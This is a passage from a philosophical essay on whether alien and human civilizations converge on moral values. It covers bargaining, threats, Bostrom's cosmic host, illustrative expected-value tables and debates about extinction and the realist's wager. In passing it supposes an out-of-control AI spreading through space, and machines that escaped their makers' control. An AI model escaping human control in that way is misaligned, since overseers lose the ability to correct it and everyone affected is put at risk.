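A person acting alone gets one dollar's worth of the shared good for each dollar they give, so they give nothing. If all 10 billion people contribute together, each dollar a person gives brings 10 billion dollars' worth of the shared good. That is worth twice as much to them as a dollar spent on their own projects. Everyone therefore prefers this arrangement to keeping their money, even though nobody has become less selfish.

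But each person would be even better off if everyone else contributed and they did not. Governments solve this by taxing people. Voluntary contracts seem less promising. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if a single person refuses, and if only 90% need to sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't. Someone who could edit their own desires might even remove their concern for the shared good before negotiations began, so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

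The shared good might not be what morality recommends. If moral realism is true, many people might care a little about whatever is really best, so it would be a natural thing to fund together. But Forethought points out that people might prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Nationalists who valued their nation's good 100 times as much as everyone's would rather pool their money with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people. Similarly, humans might all agree to fund happy human societies even if other kinds of minds could be much happier.

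### How a divided mind spends

The calculation also assumes that people add up their moral and private desires and spend each dollar where it counts most. Minds may not work this way. In the divided-minds possibility from Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, a being's values are a compromise between the moral part of its mind and the rest.

What such a civilization does depends on the terms of the compromise. If the two parts combine their desires into a single total, as in the example above, the moral part may get nothing when people act alone and nearly everything when they act together. But if each part receives a fixed budget, say 10% for the moral part, then the moral part gets $10 trillion in all three rows of the table, and making the shared good cheaper would not increase that amount.

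Forethought thinks people today behave more as if they had fixed moral budgets, since learning that a charity does an enormous amount of good per dollar very rarely leads them to give a larger share of their income. If aliens and human-descended civilizations all behaved this way, each would spend its moral budget on much the same things and the rest on whatever it had come to want through its own history. The outcomes would partly converge, even without large-scale cooperation. But if the moral budget were 10%, most of what they built might still have nothing in common.

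### Threats

Any system of bargaining also makes threats possible. Suppose that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice to bargain with.

Moral knowledge may make this worse, because the unmoved alien ethicists would know exactly which acts a moral civilization would give up the most to prevent. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

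If some people carry out their threats, the damage could be out of proportion to the resources involved. If the same resources could do 50 times as much harm as good, a civilization that spent 2% of its resources on carrying out threats would cancel all the good it did with the other 98%. A legal system might prevent this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every faction would accept a reliable one, or that it would last.

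### Shared rules and shared values

Civilizations that found a way to live without threats might appear to have come to share values when they only share rules. The forum post *Alien Axiology* confuses the two. It argues that intelligent species throughout the universe tend towards a single system of values because cooperation benefits them. According to the post, a species that exploits weaker ones invites stronger ones to treat it the same way, and in an infinite universe there is always a stronger species.

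This is at best an argument about conduct, since a species could leave its weaker neighbours alone out of fear without caring any more about them. Even then, the argument has a gap, because the stronger species would have to find out how the weaker ones had fared and decide to respond in kind. The post also mentions that Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* ends with two species that remain hostile but agree to keep the peace because each can destroy the other.

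The opposite can happen too. In another of the post's examples, aliens who believe in honouring contracts promise not to harm humanity, then kill billions of people. They explain that humans would one day have destroyed them and so prevented them from honouring thousands of future contracts. The survivors reply that honouring a contract means keeping it whatever the consequences. Both sides value honouring contracts, but the aliens try to maximise how many are honoured, while the humans think each contract forbids certain acts. Anyone negotiating with these aliens would be safer if the aliens followed the humans' rule than if they only shared the belief that honouring contracts is good.

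Civilizations that share rules but not values can act differently when circumstances change. Two civilizations might both refuse to settle inhabited planets, one because it values the inhabitants and the other because it fears punishment by its neighbours. If both learned that their neighbours had died out, only the first would have a reason to keep refusing.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom applies this idea to the whole cosmos. He uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever being or group has the preferences and agreements that prevail there. The host might consist of galactic civilizations, superintelligences, a god, or beings running our world as a computer simulation. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be so large that advanced civilizations must exist somewhere in it. Its members might follow common norms, much as countries follow the Geneva Conventions.

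These norms could arise because advanced civilizations come to want the same things, but Bostrom also describes how they could arise among civilizations with different values. Civilizations in contact could negotiate, as countries do. Even two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting.

Civilizations that never meet would have to predict each other. Suppose that each of two distant civilizations can do something the other would value, at a small cost to its own aims. One might avoid causing a kind of suffering that the other cares about wherever it occurs, while the other preserves some natural beauty that the first cares about. Neither can see what the other does. But if they reason in similar ways, each may treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. Let *c* be the cost of helping, *b* the benefit of being helped, and *p* the amount by which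 choosing to help raises the probability that the other helps too. A civilization that reasons in this way will help if

*p* × *b* > *c*.

If a civilization gains five times as much from being helped as it gives up by helping, *p* has to be more than 0.2 for helping to be worthwhile. Both civilizations could then follow the rule "help when it takes few resources" for billions of years and keep entirely different final goals. A civilization that considered only what its choice would *cause* would not help, since its choice has no effect on the other.

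Forethought argues that this kind of reasoning removes the temptation to leave contributing to others, because anyone who decides not to contribute gets evidence that everyone who reasons similarly has decided the same. The reasoning could also lead even a dictator to fund goods that many kinds of minds value. Those goods might be closer to the moral truth than anything humans would agree on alone. But civilizations that can reason this way might also be alike in valuing survival, growth and knowledge, whether or not these are good in themselves.

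For a cosmic host to guide what a civilization like ours does, several assumptions have to hold:

- Rationality: advanced civilizations reason in a way that others can understand and predict.
- Coordination: at least some of them can act together over enormous distances, perhaps without contact.
- Preferences: they have stable preferences about what happens far beyond their own territory.
- Authority: those preferences give others a moral or prudential reason to comply.
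- Discoverability: a superintelligence could work out what the preferences are.

None of these is safe. A civilization might care only about its own region, or shut itself down for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computing takes less energy. Civilizations with very different minds would have the most trouble predicting each other, and agreement between them would be the most surprising. And if one civilization can force its wishes on all the others, they are obeying without having agreed to anything.

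Bostrom suggests several reasons to comply with the host's norms. Some are prudential, since the host might reward or punish us, and others are moral. For example, if everyone else in a railway sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. He also asks why, if there is an objective morality, we should expect our species to understand it better than the average member of the host does.

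That last question gives a good reason to defer to the host's moral *beliefs*, but its norms may not express those beliefs. Bostrom mentions that each civilization's influence over the norms might depend on how much energy or computing power it has. Norms formed that way would be evidence of which civilizations were strong, and only incidentally of what is right. Cosmic norms are evidence of moral truth mainly if the members reached them by independently forming the same moral beliefs.

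Bostrom also notes that we can expect superintelligences to follow norms when doing so is prudent, but that they may need moral motives if the reasons for following them are moral. Prudential reasons may disappear as a civilization learns more. For example, a young civilization that doesn't know whether its neighbours are stronger has a good reason to support a rule that protects the weak, but it loses that reason if it later discovers that it is the strongest civilization within a billion light years.

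Norms based on bargaining also depend on what each side can check. Neighbouring civilizations could watch their common border and notice an invasion, but they would find it much harder to see what the other was doing with the billions of stars behind it. Each could therefore do more or less as it liked there. Two civilizations might stay at peace for a billion years while one filled its galaxies with happy beings and the other filled its own with staples.

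## Calculating what convergence implies for the value of alien futures

Suppose that humanity dies out and an alien civilization later settles the galaxies that our descendants would have settled. How much value the universe loses depends partly on how likely each civilization was to discover the moral truth and act on it. We can estimate the loss by combining the five steps, but nobody knows the right inputs, so every number in the worked example below is illustrative. The example shows how the steps fit together and which matter most to the estimate.

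### The chance of success

A civilization succeeds, for this purpose, if it discovers the universal moral truths, comes to care about them and shapes its future accordingly. The illustrative inputs are:

- Universal moral truths exist (the existence and universality steps together): 0.5
- If they exist, they motivate those who know them: 0.4
- A given civilization discovers them: 0.7
- A civilization that knows them and cares about them acts on them: 0.5

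The chance that one civilization succeeds is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07.

The first two inputs describe the truths themselves, so they are the same for every civilization. Only the last two vary from one civilization to another. The chance that a human-descended civilization and an alien one both succeed is therefore

0.5 × 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.5)² = 0.0245.

The chance that both civilizations succeed is about 0.025. Squaring 0.07 gives only 0.0049 because it counts the shared inputs twice. If we picture 1,000 possible universes, 200 of them contain universal truths that motivate, and neither civilization can succeed in the other 800. Within the 200, each civilization has a 35% chance, so humans succeed in 70 universes and both civilizations succeed in about 25. If we learn that one civilization succeeded, we know we live in one of the 200, and our estimate for the other rises from 0.07 to 0.35.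 Learning that one had failed would lower the estimate only to about 0.05, because we already expected failure.

The rise to 0.35 assumes that the moral truths motivate either every civilization or none. If motivation instead depends on each species' psychology, as Brink's externalism suggests, each civilization has its own 40% chance of caring about the truths. The probability that a given civilization succeeds is still 0.07, but learning that one has succeeded raises the estimate for the other only to 0.14.

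### From chances to values

Let 1 be the value of a successful future and 0 the value of an empty universe. Suppose that a failed human-descended future is worth 0.05 and a failed alien one 0.02, because humans who miss the moral truth may still care about some of the right things. The expected values are

human-descended: 0.07 × 1 + 0.93 × 0.05 = 0.1165

alien: 0.07 × 1 + 0.93 × 0.02 = 0.0886.

The alien future is worth 76% as much as the human-descended one. If neither civilization had any chance of success, the ratio would be 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%.

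A 7% chance of success makes this much difference because success is worth so much more than failure. Success contributes 0.07 of the human-descended future's value of 0.1165, or about 60%. Aliens match that part completely and achieve two-fifths of the remaining 40%, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 of the human-descended future's value.

| What changes | Chance of success | Human-descended future | Alien future | Alien as share of human-descended |
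|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.117 | 0.089 | 76% |
| Universal truths certainly exist | 0.14 | 0.183 | 0.157 | 86% |
| They certainly motivate | 0.175 | 0.216 | 0.192 | 89% |
| Every civilization discovers them | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.118 | 81% |
| All four inputs are half as large | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 45% |
| Failed futures are worth 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.535 | 0.256 | 48% |
| Failed futures are worth 0.005 and 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.075 | 0.072 | 96% |
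| A failed alien future is worth −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.117 | 0.051 | 44% |

Becoming certain that universal truths exist raises the share by only ten percentage points. Certainty about motivation would raise it slightly more, since that input starts lower. Slightly overestimating all four inputs matters much more. Halving them all divides the chance of success by 16 and brings the share close to the 40% that holds without any convergence.

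### What failure is worth

The value of failed futures affects the comparison more than any single input about moral truth. If failed futures are fairly good, success adds little value, and the comparison depends mostly on which species would have the better failed futures.

In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), MacAskill imagined a "common-sense eutopia", in which a large and very happy population lives in peace for five billion years but never leaves the solar system. About 10^22 stars are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to size, this future achieves almost none of the possible value. MacAskill finds that hard to believe. He would also hesitate to give up this future for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction, although the gamble has twice the expected size.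 But he thinks the alternatives to proportional value have serious problems too. Anyone who agrees with his intuition should assign failed futures a value much higher than 0.05.

It is also uncertain whether a human future that failed to reach the right values would be better than an alien future that failed to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that what we would want after reflection probably depends on human culture and brain structure, so our descendants are more likely to want it than aliens are. This argument is reasonable, but it supports a human advantage only if we judge futures by human preferences.

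Maxime Riche's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes several writers who are less sure. Brian Tomasik suspects that humans are unusually compassionate, so a random species that replaced us would probably be worse, though bonobos might be better. He adds that human-descended civilizations might create more of what we regard as suffering, because the minds they built would be more like ours. Anthony DiGiovanni notes that beings with values unrelated to ours would create less of both what we think good and what we think bad.

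DiGiovanni's point can reverse the comparison. Suppose a failed human-descended future is equally likely to contain 0.3 units of good or 0.2 units of suffering. Its expected value is 0.05, as in the example. Someone who thinks suffering counts twice as much as happiness would value it at −0.05, below an alien future that contained little happiness or suffering.

### Unequal chances of success

The example gives humans and aliens the same chance of success, but their chances could easily differ. If aliens are half as likely to discover the moral truths, their chance of success falls to 0.035 and their future is worth 47% of ours.

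A fairly small advantage for the aliens would remove the human lead. Because their failures are worse, they need about a 0.098 chance of success, against 0.07 for humans, to make their future as valuable as ours. They would have that chance if their probability of acting on the truths they cared about were 0.7 instead of 0.5. The probability might be higher still for a species that found it painful to act against the conclusion of a good argument. If it were 0.9, that species' future would be worth 23% more than ours.

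Someone who prefers a human future on these grounds is therefore judging that a human failure would be better than an alien one, and that aliens are not much more likely to succeed. There is little evidence for the second judgment. Surveys of ethics professors provide some evidence of how far humans act on their moral conclusions, but we have no comparable data on aliens.

### Mistakes in combining the steps

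Someone who fully accepts realism about what we ought to do can still deny that it guarantees convergence. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, argues that realism is "practically insufficient", because knowing the facts about what we ought to do still leaves open what to do. If that is true of humans who know the moral facts, it is presumably true of aliens too. Many people nevertheless reason as if realism guaranteed convergence. In the example, this means using 0.5 as the chance of success instead of 0.07, which makes the alien future worth 97% of ours.

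Treating shared inputs as independent causes a different error. It doesn't affect the 76%, since the expected value of each future depends only on that civilization's own chance of success, but it badly distorts what we should expect from a universe with many civilizations. If 100 civilizations each had an independent 7% chance, we would expect seven successes, and at least one would be almost certain. With the shared inputs, we would still expect seven on average, but the chance of at least one is only about 20%, and adding more civilizations would not raise it. Someone who hopes that there are enough aliens for one of them to get ethics right is making this mistake.

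Because of the shared inputs, bad news about humanity should also lower our expectations of aliens. If we learned only that our own descendants would fail, the expected value of an alien future would fall from 0.089 to about 0.068, which is still higher than the 0.05 we would then expect from our own future.

Another mistake is to ask whether aliens would care about the moral truth while assuming that humans would. Removing the motivation input for humans alone raises their chance of success to 0.175 and the value of their future to 0.216. The alien future is then worth only 41% of ours, almost the same as with no convergence. There may be good reasons to give humans a higher number for motivation, but they need stating, because humans don't always act on their moral views either. The professors who condemned eating meat but still had it for dinner are an example.

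The last mistake, which is harder to avoid, is to add up value across universes with and without universal moral truths as if a unit of value meant the same in both. The example does this. Such truths determine what a future is worth where they exist, but elsewhere the figures of 0.05 and 0.02 must come from some other standard, probably the values of whoever is doing the calculation. If that person thinks everything matters ten times as much when the truths exist, the alien future's share rises from 76% to 85%, even though nothing about the aliens has changed. If they think everything matters only a tenth as much, the share falls to 52%.

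Carlsmith discusses this problem in *Against the Normative Realist's Wager*. If someone accepts total utilitarianism whether or not realism is true, there is a natural common scale, since one happy life can count the same in both cases. But people's moral views often vary with their metaethics, and then there may be no natural scale. For example, total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, while average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people. Raising a lone person's welfare from 10 to 20 adds ten to both the total and the average. Doing the same for one of two people adds ten to the total but only five to the average. We can scale the two theories so that they agree on how much the first change matters or how much the second does, but not both.

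### Whether aliens could replace us

These questions came up in a 2022 online debate about human extinction. In *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, Tabarrok (2022) starts from Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys humanity's whole future. Tabarrok replies that this assumes an otherwise empty universe. If we discovered intelligent aliens nearby, we should conclude that there were many civilizations and that one of them would eventually use whatever humanity left behind. People who care equally about all sentient beings, and as much about the future as the present, should then worry much less about extinction in particular.

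It would also make them more willing to take risks. Suppose a new technology has an even chance of doubling the value of the human future or ending it. In an empty universe, the gamble is worth as much as playing safe. If aliens would take our place and their future would be worth 64% as much as ours, the gamble is worth 32% more than playing safe.

William Kiely objected in the comments that extinction would still be far worse than a war with survivors, since humanity could create enormous value in the solar system alone before meeting anyone. David Mathers thought humans were more likely than aliens to produce what we consider valuable, because our idea of value is a human one. Another commenter, Arepo, found this strange, arguing that if careful thinkers converge on value as they do in mathematics, aliens are as likely to discover it as we are. If value is arbitrary, Arepo argued, even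 humanity's descendants would probably have abandoned our values after billions of years.

Arepo's second point is important because it lowers the estimated value of a failed human future, which people rarely question. But it doesn't make humans and aliens equal. Our descendants would start from our values, so even if they drifted a long way, they could still end up closer to those values, on average, than aliens who never held them.

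Another commenter, Linch, replied to the first point that even a 20% chance that utilitarianism is peculiar to humans should lead utilitarians to prefer a human future, all else equal. Arepo thought this was too strong if it was meant to guide decisions, such as whether to search for aliens, because those would also depend on other considerations and on the exact probabilities. Linch doubted that many decisions would change as the probability went from 20% to 80%, but admitted to having no model.

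A simple model supports each of them on a different point. Suppose that aliens have no chance of success if utilitarianism is peculiar to humans, and the same chance as humans if it isn't. Suppose also that failure is worth nothing. If there is a 20% chance that utilitarianism is peculiar to humans, the alien future is worth 80% of ours in expectation, so Linch is right that a utilitarian who had to choose between the two would choose humanity. Now suppose that aliens would take over all our resources if we died out, and that we can either reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point or make the human future 0.5% more valuable.

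| Chance that utilitarianism is peculiar to humans | Gain from reducing extinction risk | Gain from improving the future |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% of the human future's value | About 0.5% |
| 80% | 0.8% | About 0.5% |

The better choice changes between 20% and 80%, as Arepo suspected. Linch's comparison also assumes "all else equal," and a modest difference between aliens and humans could change the result. If aliens were 25% more likely than humans to succeed in the cases where utilitarianism is not unique to us, the two futures would be equally valuable at 20%.

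The commenters also disagreed about whether to search for aliens. Ryan Carey suggested that consistent utilitarians should welcome the search, since aliens could wipe out humanity only in a universe where aliens were already thriving. Linch answered that the aliens might find it acceptable to torture their children, or that a signal might come from machines that had escaped their makers' control. Carey's argument works only if the aliens are thriving by our standards and not just numerous.

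### How much extinction would cost

Riche's series tries to quantify Tabarrok's argument. It separates the hypothesis that other civilizations would take most of the resources humanity left unused from the hypothesis that they would produce about as much value as we would from each unit of resources. *The convergent path to the stars* addresses the first and estimates that other civilizations would recover at least 84% of the resources we left unused. The estimate depends on a form of evidential decision theory in which people treat their choices as evidence of what their exact copies choose elsewhere. Someone who reasons this way gives extra weight to crowded universes because those contain more of that person's copies.

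If we accept the 84%, human extinction costs a fraction

1 − 0.84 × *r*

of the human future's value, where *r* is the value of an alien future relative to ours. If *r* is 0.4, the cost is 66%. With the example's 0.76 it is 36%, and if alien futures are as good as ours it is only 16%. So the more confident we are that civilizations converge, the less reason we have to prevent extinction specifically, and the more reason to improve what humanity does if it survives.

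An out-of-control AI could be worse than extinction from a pandemic, because it might spread through space and stop aliens from using the resources. *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* estimates that preventing such an AI is about three times as good as preventing extinction, if the AI produces nothing of value and alien futures are as good as ours. That factor implies that aliens would recover about two-thirds of the resources after an extinction. If they recover the same share but their futures are worth 76% of ours, the factor falls to about two, and at 40% it falls to about 1.4.

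*The convergent path to the stars* defends the second hypothesis without relying on moral truth. It describes a series of competitions that a civilization's eventual decision-makers must have won. Water-based life is likely to spread before its rivals, a species that learns well from others will dominate its planet, and countries with good access to energy and trade will overtake the rest. Those who decide how to settle space may therefore be more alike across planets than the range of possible evolved life would suggest. If so, failed alien futures might be worth about as much as failed human ones.

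The argument narrows down how alien decision-makers gained power, but it is less useful for predicting what they would do with a galaxy. Two species could both reward trade and technical skill while disagreeing completely about which beings deserve to be happy. The post also presents only the case for similarity.

Riche adds that we know so little about how a species' character affects its distant future that we should start by assuming humanity is typical. One critic later asked Riche which version of humanity this assumption refers to. If people can make our future considerably better or worse, it seems arbitrary to assume that the typical alien future is as good as the one we currently expect for ourselves. Riche answered that the difference people can make is probably tiny, perhaps under 1%, until we know much more about the effects of our actions. But if people can hardly change the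 expected value of the human future, there is less reason to work on improving it, as Riche wants them to.

### Acting as if convergence is broad

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how we should act when we don't know whether civilizations converge. They think we should give more weight to the scenario of broad convergence, partly because we can do more good there. If almost nobody converges, gaining as much power as possible may seem to be the only way to get a good future by your own standards.

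Forethought's essay supports this with a numerical example. Suppose there is no convergence and you hold a billionth of all power. The future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. A lifetime of successful power-seeking might multiply your power by 100, which would raise that fraction to a millionth, a gain of about one part in a million.

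Now suppose that convergence is broad. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it survives, the future achieves 10% of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 adds

0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

which is again one part in a million. Moorhouse and MacAskill think someone who devoted their life to the problem could do better than this. It doesn't seem absurd, since 1,000 such people would together need to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point.

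The comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks that no convergence is ten times as likely as broad convergence should require ten times the effect, so the same 1,000 people would have to raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points, which is a lot to expect of them.

Broad convergence also conflicts with Tabarrok's argument. If convergence is broad and aliens would recover 84% of our resources, they would achieve much of what humanity would have achieved. In the extreme case where their futures are as good as ours, preventing extinction is worth only 16% of the amount above. An individual would then need to raise the chance of survival by about one part in 16,000 to match the gain from power-seeking. Work that improves the future if humanity survives keeps its full value, so broad convergence favours this work more clearly than it favours preventing extinction.

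The argument is least persuasive to the people whose ambition is most dangerous. Moorhouse and MacAskill make an exception for anyone able to multiply their power enormously. But someone who already holds a thousandth of all power needs only the same hundredfold increase to control a tenth of the future. If there is no convergence, that increase gains them roughly a tenth of all the value they could hope for. To gain as much under broad convergence by making survival more likely, they would have to raise its chance by about 100 percentage points, but it can rise by only 20. Such a person could do more than most to improve the future in other ways, but they would need another reason not to seize power. Believing they might be wrong about what is good would help, as would respect for other people.

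MacAskill gives a second reason, which he presents as more debatable. He thinks he is much more likely to end up with strong preferences about the whole cosmos if convergence is broad, and with preferences closer to common sense if it isn't, so the first scenario matters more to him. This reason depends on MacAskill's own preferences and doesn't apply to someone who would care passionately about distant galaxies in either scenario.

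### The wager on realism

Some people go further and act as if moral realism were true even though they think it is probably false. They reason that if it is false, nothing really matters, so they lose nothing by ignoring that possibility. In the worked example, they would set the first input to 1, which raises the relative value of the alien future from 76% to 86%.

*Why the Irreducible Normativity Wager (Mostly) Fails*, a 2020 post by Lukas Gloor, traces a version of this reasoning to Huemer. Huemer argues that if a fact would give you a reason to act, then some evidence for the fact gives you at least a weak reason to act the same way. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that they have a moral duty to give money to charity therefore has a weak reason to do so. The wish to buy a watch could easily outweigh this reason. But if only objective reasons count, and there is no objective reason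 to buy the watch, even a 1% chance of the duty is decisive.

Carlsmith tests the wager with a story about an angel called Martha, who knows the truth about metaethics. She offers you a deal in which she gives you $100 if non-naturalist realism is true, but burns you, your family and 100 children alive if it is false. Someone who gives realism a 1% chance and thinks nothing matters without it should accept, because the offer is worth a dollar in expectation and the burning happens only if nothing matters. Carlsmith would refuse, and suggests that anyone who hesitates may not be so sure that nothing matters without realism.

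A second story allows for less extreme views. Martha now offers a red button that saves one life if non-naturalist realism is true and a blue one that saves *N* lives if it is false. Suppose you give realism a 10% chance, give 1% to the view that things matter in a purely natural world, and give the remaining 89% to nihilism, the view that there are no facts about what matters. If only lives that matter count, the buttons are equally good when

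0.10 × 1 = 0.01 × *N*,

so *N* is 10. You would therefore prefer a 10% chance of saving one person to a 90% chance of saving nine. If you also think that everything matters ten times as much under realism, *N* rises to 100. Carlsmith would choose the blue button even if *N* were less than 1.

A defender of the wager can say that these reactions are only leftover feelings, which carry no weight if nihilism is true. Carlsmith replies that if nihilism is true, there is nothing anyone ought to do or feel, so nobody ought to be indifferent either. People could go on caring about their children as much as before. He compares them to a tribe that has stopped believing in the god of its temples but still loves the temples. If a council of neighbouring tribes counts only what protects the god, it will let those temples burn to save a few bricks elsewhere, and the unbelievers can fairly object to how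 it decides.

Gloor raises three objections:

- If the idea of an objective reason is as confused as that of a square circle, we can't guess what such reasons would tell us to do.
- Nihilism gives actions no value at all, which is different from giving them a value of zero. MacAskill showed in 2013 that this makes the expected value of every action undefined for anyone who takes nihilism even slightly seriously.
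- The wager assumes that what people care about counts for nothing unless an objective reason supports it, and this is exactly what opponents of realism deny.

Gloor accepts that the first objection is weak against someone who is merely unsure whether the idea makes sense. The second is a serious problem for the arithmetic, but it affects everyone who tries to average across views that include nihilism, including readers working through Carlsmith's button thought experiments. The third is the most damaging, because it leaves the wager intact only for people whose deepest aim is to follow objective reasons, whatever they turn out to be. Gloor calls this position "metaethical fanaticism" and has met two people who said they held it.

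A more modest defender could drop the claim that things matter more if realism is true, and say only that if realism is false, they would have no idea how to work out what matters. This avoids part of Gloor's third objection. But it is still hard to believe that someone who easily decides against being burned alive would have no idea how to work out what matters.

Even a successful wager would only be a reason to care more about what happens if realism is true, not evidence that it is true. The distinction matters for aliens because realism about moral truths that we can know also affects what we should expect of them. Carlsmith points out that this kind of realism makes morality resemble mathematics, and so predicts more agreement among intelligent species than rival views do. Someone who lets the wager influence their predictions will therefore trust aliens more than the evidence supports.

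Suppose that a powerful fleet offers to share its technology if we switch off our defences. We gain something useful if realism is true and the aliens are good, but they may enslave us if realism is false. This is close to Martha's first offer, and someone who ignores every possibility in which realism is false will be inclined to accept it. Even if universal moral truths certainly existed, the chance that the crew had discovered them, cared about them and acted on them would be only 14%, given the example's other inputs.
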